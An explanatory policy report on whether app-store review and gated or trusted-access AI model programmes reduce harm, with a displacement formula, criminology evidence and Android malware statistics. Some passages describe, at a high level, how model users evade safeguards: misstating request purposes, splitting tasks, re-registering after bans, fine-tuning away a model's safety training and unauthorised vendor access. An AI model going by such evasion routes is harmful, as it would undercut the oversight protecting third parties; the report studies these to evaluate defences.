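# Does Curated Distribution Reduce Harmful Uses of AI? Evidence from App Stores and Gated Model Access

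## What curated distribution is and what it is meant to prevent

Curated distribution means supplying software or AI capabilities through a channel whose operator decides which products or users to admit and can later remove them. Familiar examples are Apple's App Store and Google Play, the main stores for iPhone and Android apps. AI developers run such channels too, since most people who use a leading model do so through the developer's servers, with an account and under a set of rules. In 2026, some developers also began reserving certain models for users they had vetted. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, for example, gave a group of launch partners and over 40 other organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced a similar arrangement for verified security workers. Both respond to the worry that a model able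 to help defenders find software flaws could also help attackers find them.

The record of how much harm such restrictions prevent is short for AI. It is longer for phones, because app stores have screened software since 2008. The two kinds of channel share enough mechanisms to make a comparison worth attempting, but they also differ in ways that limit how far findings about one apply to the other.

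### The parts of a gate

A gate is any check in a curated channel. Most gates combine review of the product, identity checks, limits on use, monitoring, and removal.

App stores review apps before release. According to Apple's *About App Store security*, automated scans check every app and update for known malware. Human reviewers check the description and screenshots for accuracy, because the most common scams disguise malware as a popular app or promise features that do not exist. Reviewers also check that the app does not request sensitive data unnecessarily. Google runs over 10,000 safety checks on each app it publishes.

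The operator of a model service usually reviews its own product. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes tests of whether a new model keeps to the company's usage rules, and tests of uplift, which is how much better a person can do a harmful task with the model than with other tools. Before launching a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, the company found that the feature could help people produce and spread spam. It launched the feature anyway, but strengthened the controls that apply after launch by adding new detection methods and a way to switch the feature off for suspicious accounts. An app store that finds a fault in another developer's app can simply refuse it, whereas Anthropic was reviewing a product it wanted to sell.

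Identity checks make it harder for banned developers and users to return. Apple admits apps only from identified developers. Google is extending identity checks to apps distributed outside its own store. Under its *Android developer verification*, protections took effect on 30 September 2026 for people installing from participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, with a worldwide extension planned for 2027. Students and hobbyists can still share an app with up to 20 devices without a government-issued ID. For model access, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which relaxes Claude's safeguards for security professionals, requires photo ID from individuals and a legal name, address and registration number from organisations. Teams that want help with offensive work, such as writing exploits, must also supply evidence that they do this work professionally.

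Limits on use apply after an app or user has been admitted. Phones use sandboxing, which prevents an app from reaching user data without authorisation, as Apple's *App security overview* explains. Model services use classifiers, which are AI models that monitor a conversation for particular kinds of violation. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to write malware, Anthropic's system can add instructions that steer the answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows how much these limits can restrict a model. Claude Fable 5.2, which is generally available, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations may use, are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that block or weaken its performance in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology.

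Monitoring catches what review missed. Play Protect, Android's built-in scanner, checks every app on a phone once a day, wherever the app came from, according to Google's *On-device protections*. Apple also relies on user reviews, since an app that hides its behaviour from Apple's reviewers may still show it to customers. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and examines the summaries together, because some misuse, such as an automated influence campaign, may be visible only across many interactions. This requires stored records, and the company keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default.

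The last part of curated distribution is removal. Apple takes malicious apps out of the store and can notify the people who downloaded them. Google goes further and deletes the most harmful apps from users' phones. It disables milder ones, which the owner can turn back on. A model service mostly removes users. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* reports 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025.

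### The ladder of model release

Whether a developer can operate these parts depends on how it releases the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a website or chat window, access through an API (an interface that lets other software send queries to the model), downloadable, and fully open. In the standard example of staged release, OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, studying possible harms along the way. A downloadable model comes with its weights, the numbers produced by training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. A fully open model also comes with every other component, including the training data.

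Solaiman treats gated versus public access as a separate decision that a developer can make for hosted, API and downloadable models. Vetted access has since become important enough to be its own level, and four levels are enough for judging gates.

| Rung | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff | Everything, including never releasing it |
| Trusted access | Vetted people and organisations | Monitor, limit and revoke, with good knowledge of who each user is |
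| Public API | Anyone who opens an account and keeps to the rules | Monitor, limit and revoke, with less knowledge of each user |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with the hardware and skill | Enforce a licence, with difficulty |

The second rung is a trusted-access programme, which is a stricter tier of gated model access. Gated model access means any use of a model through the developer's servers and under the developer's rules. Even on the bottom rung, not literally "anyone" can use a system. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes releasing a system from giving people access to it, because people also need the resources to run it and an interface they can use.

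The theory behind the upper rungs comes largely from Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022), which treats a trained model as both a tool and information, in the form of a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. Doing so safely takes two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping the use controls by altering the model or building a copy. Use controls achieve little without this second set, because a user who holds the file can retrain the model to do what its developer had prevented.

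Shevlane thinks a developer cannot allow only the beneficial uses by publishing part of the file, because no amount of this "how to" information enables those uses alone. He gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive outputs, so they released the model but held back the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either could not produce text or found substitute code online and had a fully working model. Choosing recipients carefully helps somewhat, but Solaiman calls gated downloads unreliable because researchers share within their circles and the developer cannot see them do it. In 2022, the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its first hosted release.

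*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes a graded access policy for cybersecurity. It recommends promoting access to low-risk capabilities, managing access to riskier ones, and denying the most dangerous by default to all but a few defenders. The trusted-access programmes of the following year closely resemble this policy. The paper also concedes that determined adversaries will get similar capabilities anyway, by using open models just behind the frontier, by theft, or by building their own.

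### Where apps and models differ

App stores screen suppliers mostly to protect the people who install apps, while model services screen users mostly to protect third parties. The victim of a fake banking app is the phone's owner, but the victim of a phishing campaign written with a chatbot may never have had an account with the chatbot's developer. Exceptions include stalkerware, which one person installs to spy on another, and Anthropic's tests of how Claude handles self-harm, which are partly meant to protect the user. The difference still holds for most of the harm at issue here, and it matters a good deal for what screening can achieve.

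Phone owners usually want the protection an app store provides. They don't go looking for banking trojans, so when a store rejects one, the criminal has to persuade them to act against their own interests and install it through another channel. This sometimes works. Scammers talk people into turning off their phone's defences, which is why Google now prevents users from turning off Play Protect during phone calls.

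A malicious model user tries to get around the gate from the start. They can lie about the purpose of a request, break a task into harmless-looking pieces, open a new account after a ban, or try another company's model. None of this requires a victim's cooperation. Displacement, in which people stopped at one channel continue through another, should therefore be easier with AI than with apps. If so, success rates from app stores will tend to overstate how well model gates work.

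App review and gated model access also involve checking different things. A reviewer can scan an app, run it and compare it with known malware. But a model may receive the same request to find a weak point in a piece of code from the engineer who maintains it and from a thief. OpenAI concludes that risk depends on the user and the signals of trust around them, as well as on the model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, likewise separate how capable a system may become from who may have access to that capability. This is a fair reason to check users' identities, although identity is only very indirect evidence of intent.

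Apps and models also differ in how far a mistake can be corrected after release. A store that has admitted a bad app can withdraw it, and on Android, Google can also delete it from users' phones. A hosted model is even easier to correct, because users never had a copy. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, can't withdraw or delete the copies people already have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a collaboration of more than 100 independent experts, describes such releases as irreversible. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, also treats publication as the critical boundary, because the developer can no longer update filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down on copies that have been released.

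Product review also loses much of its value at that point. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Tests of the original model reveal little about how a version altered in this way will behave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts leading open-weight models less than a year behind leading closed ones, so developers who restrict access to a capability may have only months before an ungated model offers something close to it.

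### Three questions about a gate

The claim that a gate works can mean three things, and people who operate gates tend to slide between them.

A gated channel is cleaner than the others if a smaller share of what it distributes is harmful or unwanted. For apps, the usual measure is the detection ratio, the share of all installs through a channel that are unwanted apps. These are malware or programs that security tools flag as potentially harmful, such as aggressive adware. Apple claims this kind of advantage for the App Store when it warns of a greater prevalence of malware now that iPhone users in the European Union can install apps from elsewhere.

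A store may have a low detection ratio partly because of who uses it. People who sideload (install apps from outside the device's official or pre-approved stores) may be looking for pirated games or gambling apps, and would encounter more harmful apps under any rules. Isolating the effect of curation requires a case where curation changed while the users stayed as similar as possible.

To determine whether total harm falls, a study has to track whether the people stopped by the gate cause harm elsewhere, which is called displacement. It also has to count leakage, which is access to a gated capability by people the gate was meant to exclude. The net reduction in harm is what remains after accounting for both.

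The answers can differ widely even when all are correct, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 installs from an official store is an unwanted app, compared with 10 in 1,000 elsewhere. The store's rate is a tenth of the rate elsewhere, a difference of 9 per 1,000. But if the store's rate would be 3 in 1,000 without its gate, because its customers are fairly cautious anyway, the gate prevents only 2 bad installs per 1,000. If half of those reach the same victims by another route, the net reduction is 1 per 1,000, which is the only one of the three figures that measures harm prevented.

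The numbers that operators publish most readily are not enough to answer any of the three questions. Google reports that in 2025 it kept over 1.75 million rule-breaking apps off Google Play and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts, and takes this as a sign that its protections discourage bad actors. That may be right, but the count would also rise if more bad actors were trying, or if the same ones tried more often. Anthropic's total of banned accounts has the same weakness. With AI, even comparing channels is hard, because a developer can count the misuse it detects on its own servers, but nobody keeps a comparable log of what people do with a downloaded model on their own machines.

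## How to calculate the effect of a gate on harm

How much a gate reduces harm overall depends on how much harmful use would pass through the channel without it, how much of that use it stops, how many of the people it stops go elsewhere, and how much harm they do there.

### The formula

Suppose that without a gate on one company's model, people would do 1,000 units of harm a year with AI, 800 of them with that model. The company adds a gate that stops 90% of the model's harmful use, which accounts for 720 units. Of the people it stops, 70% switch to another model. They would have done 504 units of harm with the original model, but the other model is less capable, so they do only half as much, or 252. The gate therefore prevents 720 − 252 = 468 units, which is 47% of the original 1,000.

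In symbols:

- *c* is the share of harmful use that would run through the channel if it had no gate (0.8 in the example).
- *b* is the share of that use the gate stops (0.9).
- *d* is the share of the people stopped who go elsewhere (0.7).
- *q* is the harm they do there, relative to what they would have done through the channel (0.5).

The gate stops *c* × *b* of all harm. A share *d* × *q* of what it stopped comes back through other channels, and the rest stays prevented. The net reduction *R* is therefore

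*R* = *c* × *b* × (1 − *d* × *q*)

The values above are invented, but they show how misleading it can be to measure misuse only inside the channel. The company in the example could truthfully report that it stops 90% of misuse on its servers, which is almost twice the percentage reduction in total harm.

Leakage lowers *b*. If one in ten of the people the gate would have stopped gets in with a borrowed or stolen account, *b* falls to 0.81 and *R* to 42%. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. Leaked model weights would be much worse than a leaked account, because everyone the gate had stopped could then use a full-strength copy elsewhere, raising *q* to about 1.

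The result is also very sensitive to *q*. Suppose a rival releases an open-weight model that is nearly as good, so that people who switch do 90% of the harm they would have done. *R* then falls from 47% to 27%, although the gate works as well as before. Stricter vetting recovers little of this loss. Raising *b* from 0.9 to 0.99 would be very hard, and it would add less than 3 percentage points to *R*.

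*R* is negative if *d* × *q* is greater than 1, because the people who leave then do more harm in total than the gate stopped. This could happen if a gate pushed people from a monitored model to an equally capable one without safeguards.

*q* also depends on other developers' choices, and is much lower for a person banned by one company if its rivals also have gates. Just Security similarly argues that safeguards can work as a strategy only if every model with the dangerous capability has them, including Chinese open models.

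### Why people say that gating buys time

Many supporters of gating describe it as temporary because of the fall from 47% to 27%. Restricting Mythos "only buys time", in Just Security's words, because rivals are likely to develop similar capabilities and Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months.

Toner makes this argument most fully in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Training the best model costs more each year, but once a model reaches a given level of ability, the cost of reproducing that level falls quickly. A policy that limits access to a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, therefore has to restrict more and more people. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land is a suspect. She would rather treat the gap between the best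 models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how much extra harm the gate prevents during this period. Suppose harm would run at 100 units a month without the gate, and *q* stays at 0.5 for eight months before jumping to 0.9. Eight months is about how far open-weight models trail the frontier, according to *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026). The gate prevents 47 units a month during the gap and 27 afterwards, and the extra 20 units a month add up to about 160 over the eight months.

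Repairs can prevent more harm than the gap itself because they outlast it. Suppose defenders use the eight-month head start to fix flaws that would have accounted for a tenth of the remaining harm, and would not have fixed them otherwise. The remaining harm of 73 units a month then falls by about 7. After 22 months, the repairs have prevented as much harm as the gap did.

It is less clear whether defenders make these repairs. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the main test so far, and its public record is discouraging. According to company figures quoted in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects by 22 May and knew of 97 that had been patched. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security vendor VulnCheck, reports that Anthropic's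 list had grown to 37,966 findings by November, of which the company had marked 217 as fixed. VulnCheck counted nearly 12,000 new findings since September and only 15 new fixes. Some of the findings were also poor. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

These figures probably understate the number of repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the list covers only open-source software, so it omits any flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. That omission could be large, since The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October. Publication is also delayed, because Anthropic follows the industry convention of disclosing a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45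 days after a patch becomes available if that comes sooner.

The number of fixes is a crude measure of harm prevented. Attackers have historically exploited only 5–6% of known flaws, according to Just Security, so a few hundred well-chosen fixes could prevent more harm than thousands of others. A fix also protects people only after they install it, which typically takes weeks or months. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that defenders often adopt new AI tools more slowly than attackers.

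The head start is also shared unevenly. CEPS (2026), a European think tank, notes that Glasswing's early access went to companies like Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, and that the head start helps only if it reaches defenders who could not already afford to protect themselves. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that access to a model does little for organisations such as hospitals, utilities and port authorities unless they have the staff and tools to use it, and they want governments to pay for both.

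Cybersecurity is probably a favourable case for buying time, because defenders can use a model to find and fix the same flaws it would help attackers find. Biology looks harder, because a few months of early access to a model would do less to speed up the measures Toner suggests, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing broad vaccines and stockpiling protective equipment.

### Evidence on displacement

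Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, mostly by asking whether a measure against burglary or robbery in one place moves the crime to another. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which tries to make particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding instead of changing the people who commit them. A gate is a measure of this kind. The evaluations contained 574 checks for side effects. Displacement appeared in 26% of them, and diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls among targets the measure did not cover, appeared in 27%.

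The review also looked at 13 studies with enough data to compare the gains from the measure with the displacement to other places. On average, the displacement was smaller than the gains, which means that *d* × *q* in the formula was less than 1.

The 26% is the share of checks that found any displacement, whereas *d* is the share of offenders who moved, so the 26% can't be used as a value for *d*. The checks were also often weak. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, and many of the studies were too poorly designed to support a firm conclusion either way. The checks would also have missed some displacement, for example if burglars had turned to internet fraud.

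The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* also breaks down 572 of the checks by type. The breakdown shows a pattern that matters for AI and that isn't visible in the overall balance between displacement and diffusion.

| What offenders might change | Checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
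| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactics | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Diffusion was more common than displacement only for place. Across the other four types combined, displacement appeared in 28% of checks and diffusion in 17%. Someone who switches from one AI model to another is changing tools, which seems closer to changing tactics than to changing neighbourhoods. The reassuring evidence therefore comes mostly from displacement by place, the type least like switching models.

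Still, the research gives good reasons to doubt that everyone stopped by a gate will keep trying. Offenders prefer places and methods they know, and learning new ones takes effort. Many are opportunists who give up when an easy chance disappears. The Center describes a case similar to an identity check on model users. New identification procedures in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no sign that the offenders had moved to other crimes.

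Much of this protection comes from distance and effort, which matter less online. *e-crime solutions and crime displacement*, published by the Australian Institute of Criminology in 2003, listed reasons to expect more displacement online. Offenders can reach targets remotely, choose countries with weak laws, and share new methods quickly in chat rooms, where it is also easy to find replacements for anyone arrested. The paper had no direct measurements of this, and it cited a Canadian study that suggested otherwise. When counterfeiting credit cards became easier, most of the people who took it up had not been altering stolen cards before, apparently because the two crimes required different skills and contacts.

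Better measurements now exist for one online crime. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied police action against "booters", websites that let unskilled customers knock other people offline by flooding their connections with traffic. In December 2022, police seized the domains of 48 of the largest booters. Of these, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. The reopened sites drew 80–90% fewer visits than the originals, but the number of attacks worldwide fell by only 20–40% and recovered within about six weeks as new services appeared. The seizures may not have caused all of that fall, because attacks often dip around Christmas. A second round of seizures in May 2023 had no clear effect on attacks, and every seized booter returned.

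For booters, *d* × *q* seems to have approached 1 within two months. A customer could find an equally good replacement for a few dollars, and about a quarter of the visitors Vu and colleagues tracked went to more than one of the seized sites. AI models are less interchangeable, at least while one is clearly ahead. Users can switch models easily, but the next model may be less useful, so *q* matters more than *d* for AI.

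### Marginal risk

Estimating *q* requires knowing what people could do without the gated model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) provides a framework for this based on marginal risk, which is the extra risk of deliberate misuse that an open model creates compared with closed models or older technology, such as web search. For example, releasing a model that explains something already on Wikipedia adds little risk, even if the information is dangerous.

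The framework has six steps. An analyst specifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes the risk that already exists without open models and the defences against it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk. The last two steps are asking how easily defences could adapt and stating the remaining assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They added that an incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but it does not show on its own that open models increase it.

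In one of their two examples, automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk to be low because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. In the other, fake sexual images of real people, they judged it to be considerable. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open image models made them much easier for unskilled people to create, and those models could run on a phone.

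The cybersecurity judgement has held up poorly. It was based on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, but Mythos can now find and exploit unknown flaws with little human help. The problem lies more with the evidence available in 2024 than with the framework, in which analysts state their assumptions so that others can revisit them.

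The main addition to the formula is a floor under *q*. Even if every AI developer had a perfect gate, some people would still cause harm using search engines, older software or their own skill. If they could do 60% as much harm that way, *q* could not fall below 0.6 for them. A gate can remove only the uplift they get from the model. The same comparison applies to *b*, because Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe when users can get around its safeguards.

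*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models, and that a comparison made on release day can go out of date. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot account for risks nobody has thought of and does not weigh the risks of openness against the benefits, and both limits also apply to the formula.

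### Where the formula can mislead

Because the formula uses averages, it can greatly overstate a gate's effect if the most harmful users are also the hardest to stop. Suppose that 100 people misuse a model, of whom 95 casual users cause 20% of the harm and five committed users cause the other 80%. A gate that stops 95% of the casual users and 30% of the committed ones would stop about 92% of the misusers but prevent only 43% of the harm.

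Displacement makes the difference larger. If *d* × *q* is 0.1 for casual users, who mostly give up, and 0.9 for committed ones, the true net reduction is about 20%, but averaging over people would give 81%. Criminology suggests that real groups differ in this direction, since career criminals are more likely than opportunists to look for another way. Analysts should therefore weight each quantity by harm and, where possible, calculate it separately for different kinds of user.

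A gate may deter people who would otherwise have misused the model. These people should be counted in *b*, but they do not appear in any log of refusals or bans. If 400 of 1,000 would-be misusers never try and the gate stops 480 of the other 600, the success rate calculated from the log is 80%, but the true rate is 88%.

Deterrence can have a large effect. Vu and colleagues describe a British campaign that used adverts to warn people searching for booters. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, and attacks on British targets stayed flat for six months while attacks elsewhere rose. The effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped.

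A gate could also deter people from causing harm through other channels, an effect criminologists call diffusion of benefits. The formula would then need an extra term, (1 − *c*) × *g*, where *g* is the share of harm through those channels that the gate prevents. In ordinary crime, diffusion happens partly because offenders are unsure how far a measure reaches. Someone running a downloaded model at home knows that a company's account checks don't apply to it, so *g* is probably close to zero for open-weight models.

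*The average share of attempts blocked is a poor measure of protection against rare catastrophes.* Stopping 90% of spam or fraud attempts is a large improvement even though 10% succeed, but when an attack could kill thousands of people, one success may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If ten capable groups try independently and the gate has a 90% chance of stopping each one, there is a 65% chance that at least one gets through.

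Experience also provides very little evidence of how well a gate prevents rare catastrophes. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year and a gate halves it, the chance of getting through a decade without one rises only from about 90% to 95%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence that the gate had worked, even though halving the risk might matter more than all its other effects.

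## Malware rates inside and outside official app stores

*How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2021) compared the main ways apps reach phones, using records from 12 million Android devices between June and September 2019. Google Play had a lower rate of unwanted apps than any other large channel, but it delivered two-thirds of all unwanted installs because nearly nine in ten of all installs came from there. Google has published much wider gaps between its store and other sources, most recently "over 90 times", but its figures count different things. None of them measures how much harm would be prevented if fewer people used the other sources.

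### How the researchers traced and labelled apps

NortonLifeLock, which sells antivirus software, and the IMDEA Software Institute in Madrid carried out the research, according to the news outlet NDTV. The records covered 1.7 billion installs and came from users of a security company's antivirus app who had agreed to share their data. Android keeps track of which app installed each of the others on a phone, and the antivirus app sent this information to the company when it checked an app's reputation. The researchers could therefore tell whether an app was installed by Google Play, another store, a browser or something else.

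A malicious installer can copy the name of a legitimate one, so the researchers also looked for each installer's digital signature elsewhere in the same phone's records. They found it for 24% of installs, about 413 million, and based their main results on those. This step was more likely to exclude trusted installers, because the antivirus app rechecked them less often. Excluding them could have made some channels look worse than they were. When the researchers repeated the analysis with all 1.7 billion installs, Play's detection ratio stayed at 0.6%, while the ratio for alternative markets rose from 3.2% to 3.9%.

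The researchers counted a file as unwanted if at least four antivirus programs flagged it on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many such programs. By that standard, 18% of devices encountered an unwanted app during the four months. The share rises to 24% if the cut-off is two programs and falls to 10% if it is fourteen. Because of VirusTotal's limits, the researchers could check only 13% of the files, though these included every file with a bad reputation. They treated the rest as clean, so the true share of affected devices was probably higher.

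| Channel | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Detection ratio (by file) | Unwanted rate per install, relative to Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% | 1 |
| Alternative markets | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% | 2.4 |
| Backups and phone transfers | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% | 3.1 |
| Files installed by hand | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% | 19 |
| Pre-installed software | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% | 19 |
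| Web browsers | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 3.8% | Too few to calculate |

Smaller or unidentified channels account for the other 4% of installs. Web downloads had the highest detection ratio in the table but were very rare. They may have been undercounted, because the records don't show where people got the files they installed by hand, and many could have come from websites.

Kotzias and colleagues calculated their detection ratios from distinct app files, so each file counts once no matter how many people install it. The last column instead divides each channel's share of unwanted installs by its share of all installs, then compares the result with Play's. Alternative markets were 5 times as risky as Play by file, but only 2.4 times as risky by install. Files installed by hand were 4 times as risky as Play by file and 19 times as risky by install.

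Two of the most common unwanted programs rank differently by number of files than by number of devices. Necro, which secretly downloads other malware, reached 680,000 devices through only 985 files, and had been found inside popular Play apps such as the document scanner CamScanner. Jiagu, a tool for disguising an app's code, appeared in about 250 times as many files (248,000) but on fewer devices (577,000). Some of the Jiagu files were probably false alarms, because legitimate developers also use tools like it.

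Detection ratios also varied widely among alternative markets. By file, they were 0.7% for Amazon's store, 0.9% for Vivo's, 1.1% for Xiaomi's, 1.2% for Samsung's and 2.8% for Oppo's. The Iranian stores MyKet and Bazaar had ratios of 4.4% and 10.5%, and Huawei's store had 11.7%, about 19 times Play's ratio. Some alternative stores are evidently nearly as clean as Play, so a rule that treats every source outside Play as equally dangerous would restrict Amazon's customers for very little benefit.

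### Why the cleanest large channel delivered most of the unwanted apps

Play delivered most of the unwanted apps because it handled 6.8 times as many installs as all other channels combined, even though their average rate of unwanted apps per install was about 3.3 times Play's.

A rough estimate from the same shares is that unwanted installs would have fallen by about 23% if every other channel had been as clean as Play. Of every 1,000 unwanted installs, 675 came from Play and 325 from elsewhere. At Play's rate, the other channels would have delivered about 99 (675 × 12.8 ÷ 87.2), bringing the total to 774. Using all 1.7 billion installs instead of the smaller set, the fall is about 18%.

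In the formula for net reduction, *c*, the share of harm that comes through these channels, is 0.325, and *b*, the share of that harm that the improvement stops, is about 0.7. Multiplying them gives the 23%, which assumes that none of the stopped harm returns by another route. If half of it did, the reduction would be about 11%.

Limits on sideloading would probably reduce unwanted installs by less than 23%, even without displacement. If only alternative markets and manually installed files had matched Play's rate, unwanted installs would have fallen by about 16%. Most of the remaining reduction would have come from pre-installed software and backups, which warnings about unknown sources don't affect. Phone makers and mobile networks choose the pre-installed software, often for advertising money, and backups can carry an unwanted app from an old phone to a new one. Even 16% overstates the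 effect of such limits, because some of the alternative markets belong to phone makers and come with the phone.

These percentages describe the benefit of extending Play's standard to other channels, not the benefit Play's gate already provides. If installs from Play had been unwanted at the average rate of the other channels, there would have been about 2.5 times as many unwanted installs. By that comparison, Play's gate prevented more unwanted installs than extending it would. But the other channels are a poor guide to what Play would be like without its gate, since some of them also screen apps and their users may take more risks.

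A popular AI model could be in the same position as Play. If it has most of the users, it may account for most AI misuse even if its users are less likely to misuse it than people who run open-weight models. Its developer could then truthfully report a low misuse rate while having more harm left to prevent than anyone else.

### What Google's ratios count

Google's *Android Security & Privacy 2018 Year In Review* (2019) contains the earliest of the company's three best-known ratios. Google found potentially harmful apps on 0.08% of devices that used only Play and on 0.68% of devices that had also installed apps from elsewhere, and described the second rate as eight times the first. It had initially published 0.76% for the second group, covering the first three quarters of 2018, but later corrected the figure and attributed the error to a bug, according to the news site Android Authority.

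Google's data for that year also support several much larger ratios.

| Measure, 2018 | Google Play | Outside Google Play | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices with a harmful app | 0.08% | 0.68% | 8 |
| Harmful share of installs | 0.04% | 0.92% | 23 |
| The same, without click fraud | 0.017% | About 0.80% | 47 |
| Harmful share of attempted installs | 0.04% | About 3.3% | About 83 |

The first row compares phones, whereas the others compare single installs. Suppose someone installs 50 apps from Play and one from a website, and the website's app is 23 times as likely to be harmful as each of the others. Their total risk rises from 50 units to 73, so their phone is only about 1.5 times as likely to have a harmful app. The ratio for devices therefore depends on both how many apps people sideload and how dangerous those apps are. Google's device figures also exclude harmful apps that owners installed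 after seeing a warning, which probably lowered the rate more for people who sideload than for people who use only Play.

The third row shows the effect of changing the definition of harm. Click fraud apps secretly click on adverts, which mostly hurts advertisers. Google began counting these apps as harmful in 2018, and the harmful share of Play installs doubled from 0.02% to 0.04%. If Google had still excluded them, the share would have fallen by 31%.

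The last row is an estimate. Google said its Play Protect scanner stopped 73% of attempts to install harmful apps from outside Play. If the 0.92% covers only completed installs, about 3.3% of attempted installs were harmful. The ratio for attempts measures how hard criminals try to spread harmful apps, while the ratio for completed installs measures what remains after the scanner blocks some of them.

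The next ratio came in March 2025, when *Strengthening our app ecosystem* (Frey, 2025) reported that Google had found over 50 times more malware from "Internet-sideloaded sources" than on Google Play. Frey, a Google vice-president, repeated the figure that August in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, which announced identity checks for developers outside the store. Internet-sideloading means getting apps through browsers, messaging apps or file managers (Google, 2024). It excludes other app stores, so the comparison is narrower than the one for 2018, which covered everything outside Play.

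In March 2026, as it opened those identity checks to all developers, Google put the ratio at over 90. This time it referred only to "sideloaded sources", which might include other app stores. Google did not explain how it calculated the 50 or the 90, or say whether it was comparing devices, installs or distinct malicious apps.

If the 50 is a rate per install, it is close to the 47 in the 2018 data and quite believable. *Developer verification*, from the security company Malwarebytes, presents it as an amount, with 50 times more malware coming from sideloaded sources than from Play. If that meant installs, Play would account for less than 2% of malware installs, which would be very hard to reconcile with the 67% that Kotzias and colleagues found, even allowing for their broader definition of an unwanted app.

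The ratio could also be based on a count of distinct malicious apps. Google says Play Protect found over 13 million new malicious apps outside Play in 2024 and more than 27 million in 2025. That number roughly doubled over about the same period in which the published ratio rose from 50 to 90, but this doesn't prove that Google was counting apps. If it was, the ratio could have risen because criminals made more altered copies of the same malware or because Google's scanner improved, without any phone owner being at greater risk.

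Even if the malware rate for sideloading really were 90 times Play's, sideloading would be the main source of malware only if people did enough of it. In the 2019 data, files installed by hand made up 0.7% of installs, so their rate would have had to be about 125 times Play's to deliver as many unwanted apps as Play did. According to more recent Google figures reported in *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026), apps that developers have registered with the company account for over 99% of Android installs worldwide. If each install in the remaining 1% were 90 times as likely to be malware, that 1% would deliver slightly less than half of the total. The 1% may leave out some sideloaded installs, because developers can register apps that they distribute through their own websites.

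### How definitions and interests affect the numbers

Google found harmful apps on 0.45% of all Android devices running Play Protect in 2018. A year later, Kotzias and colleagues found that 18% of devices had encountered an unwanted app, about 40 times Google's rate. Part of the gap comes from timing, because Google counted apps present when it scanned a device, while the researchers counted any that appeared over four months. The researchers also included aggressive adware and other nuisances that Google mostly excludes. But they found malware alone on 11% of devices, so the broader definition can't explain the whole gap. They also used antivirus programs from many companies, while Google used only its own.

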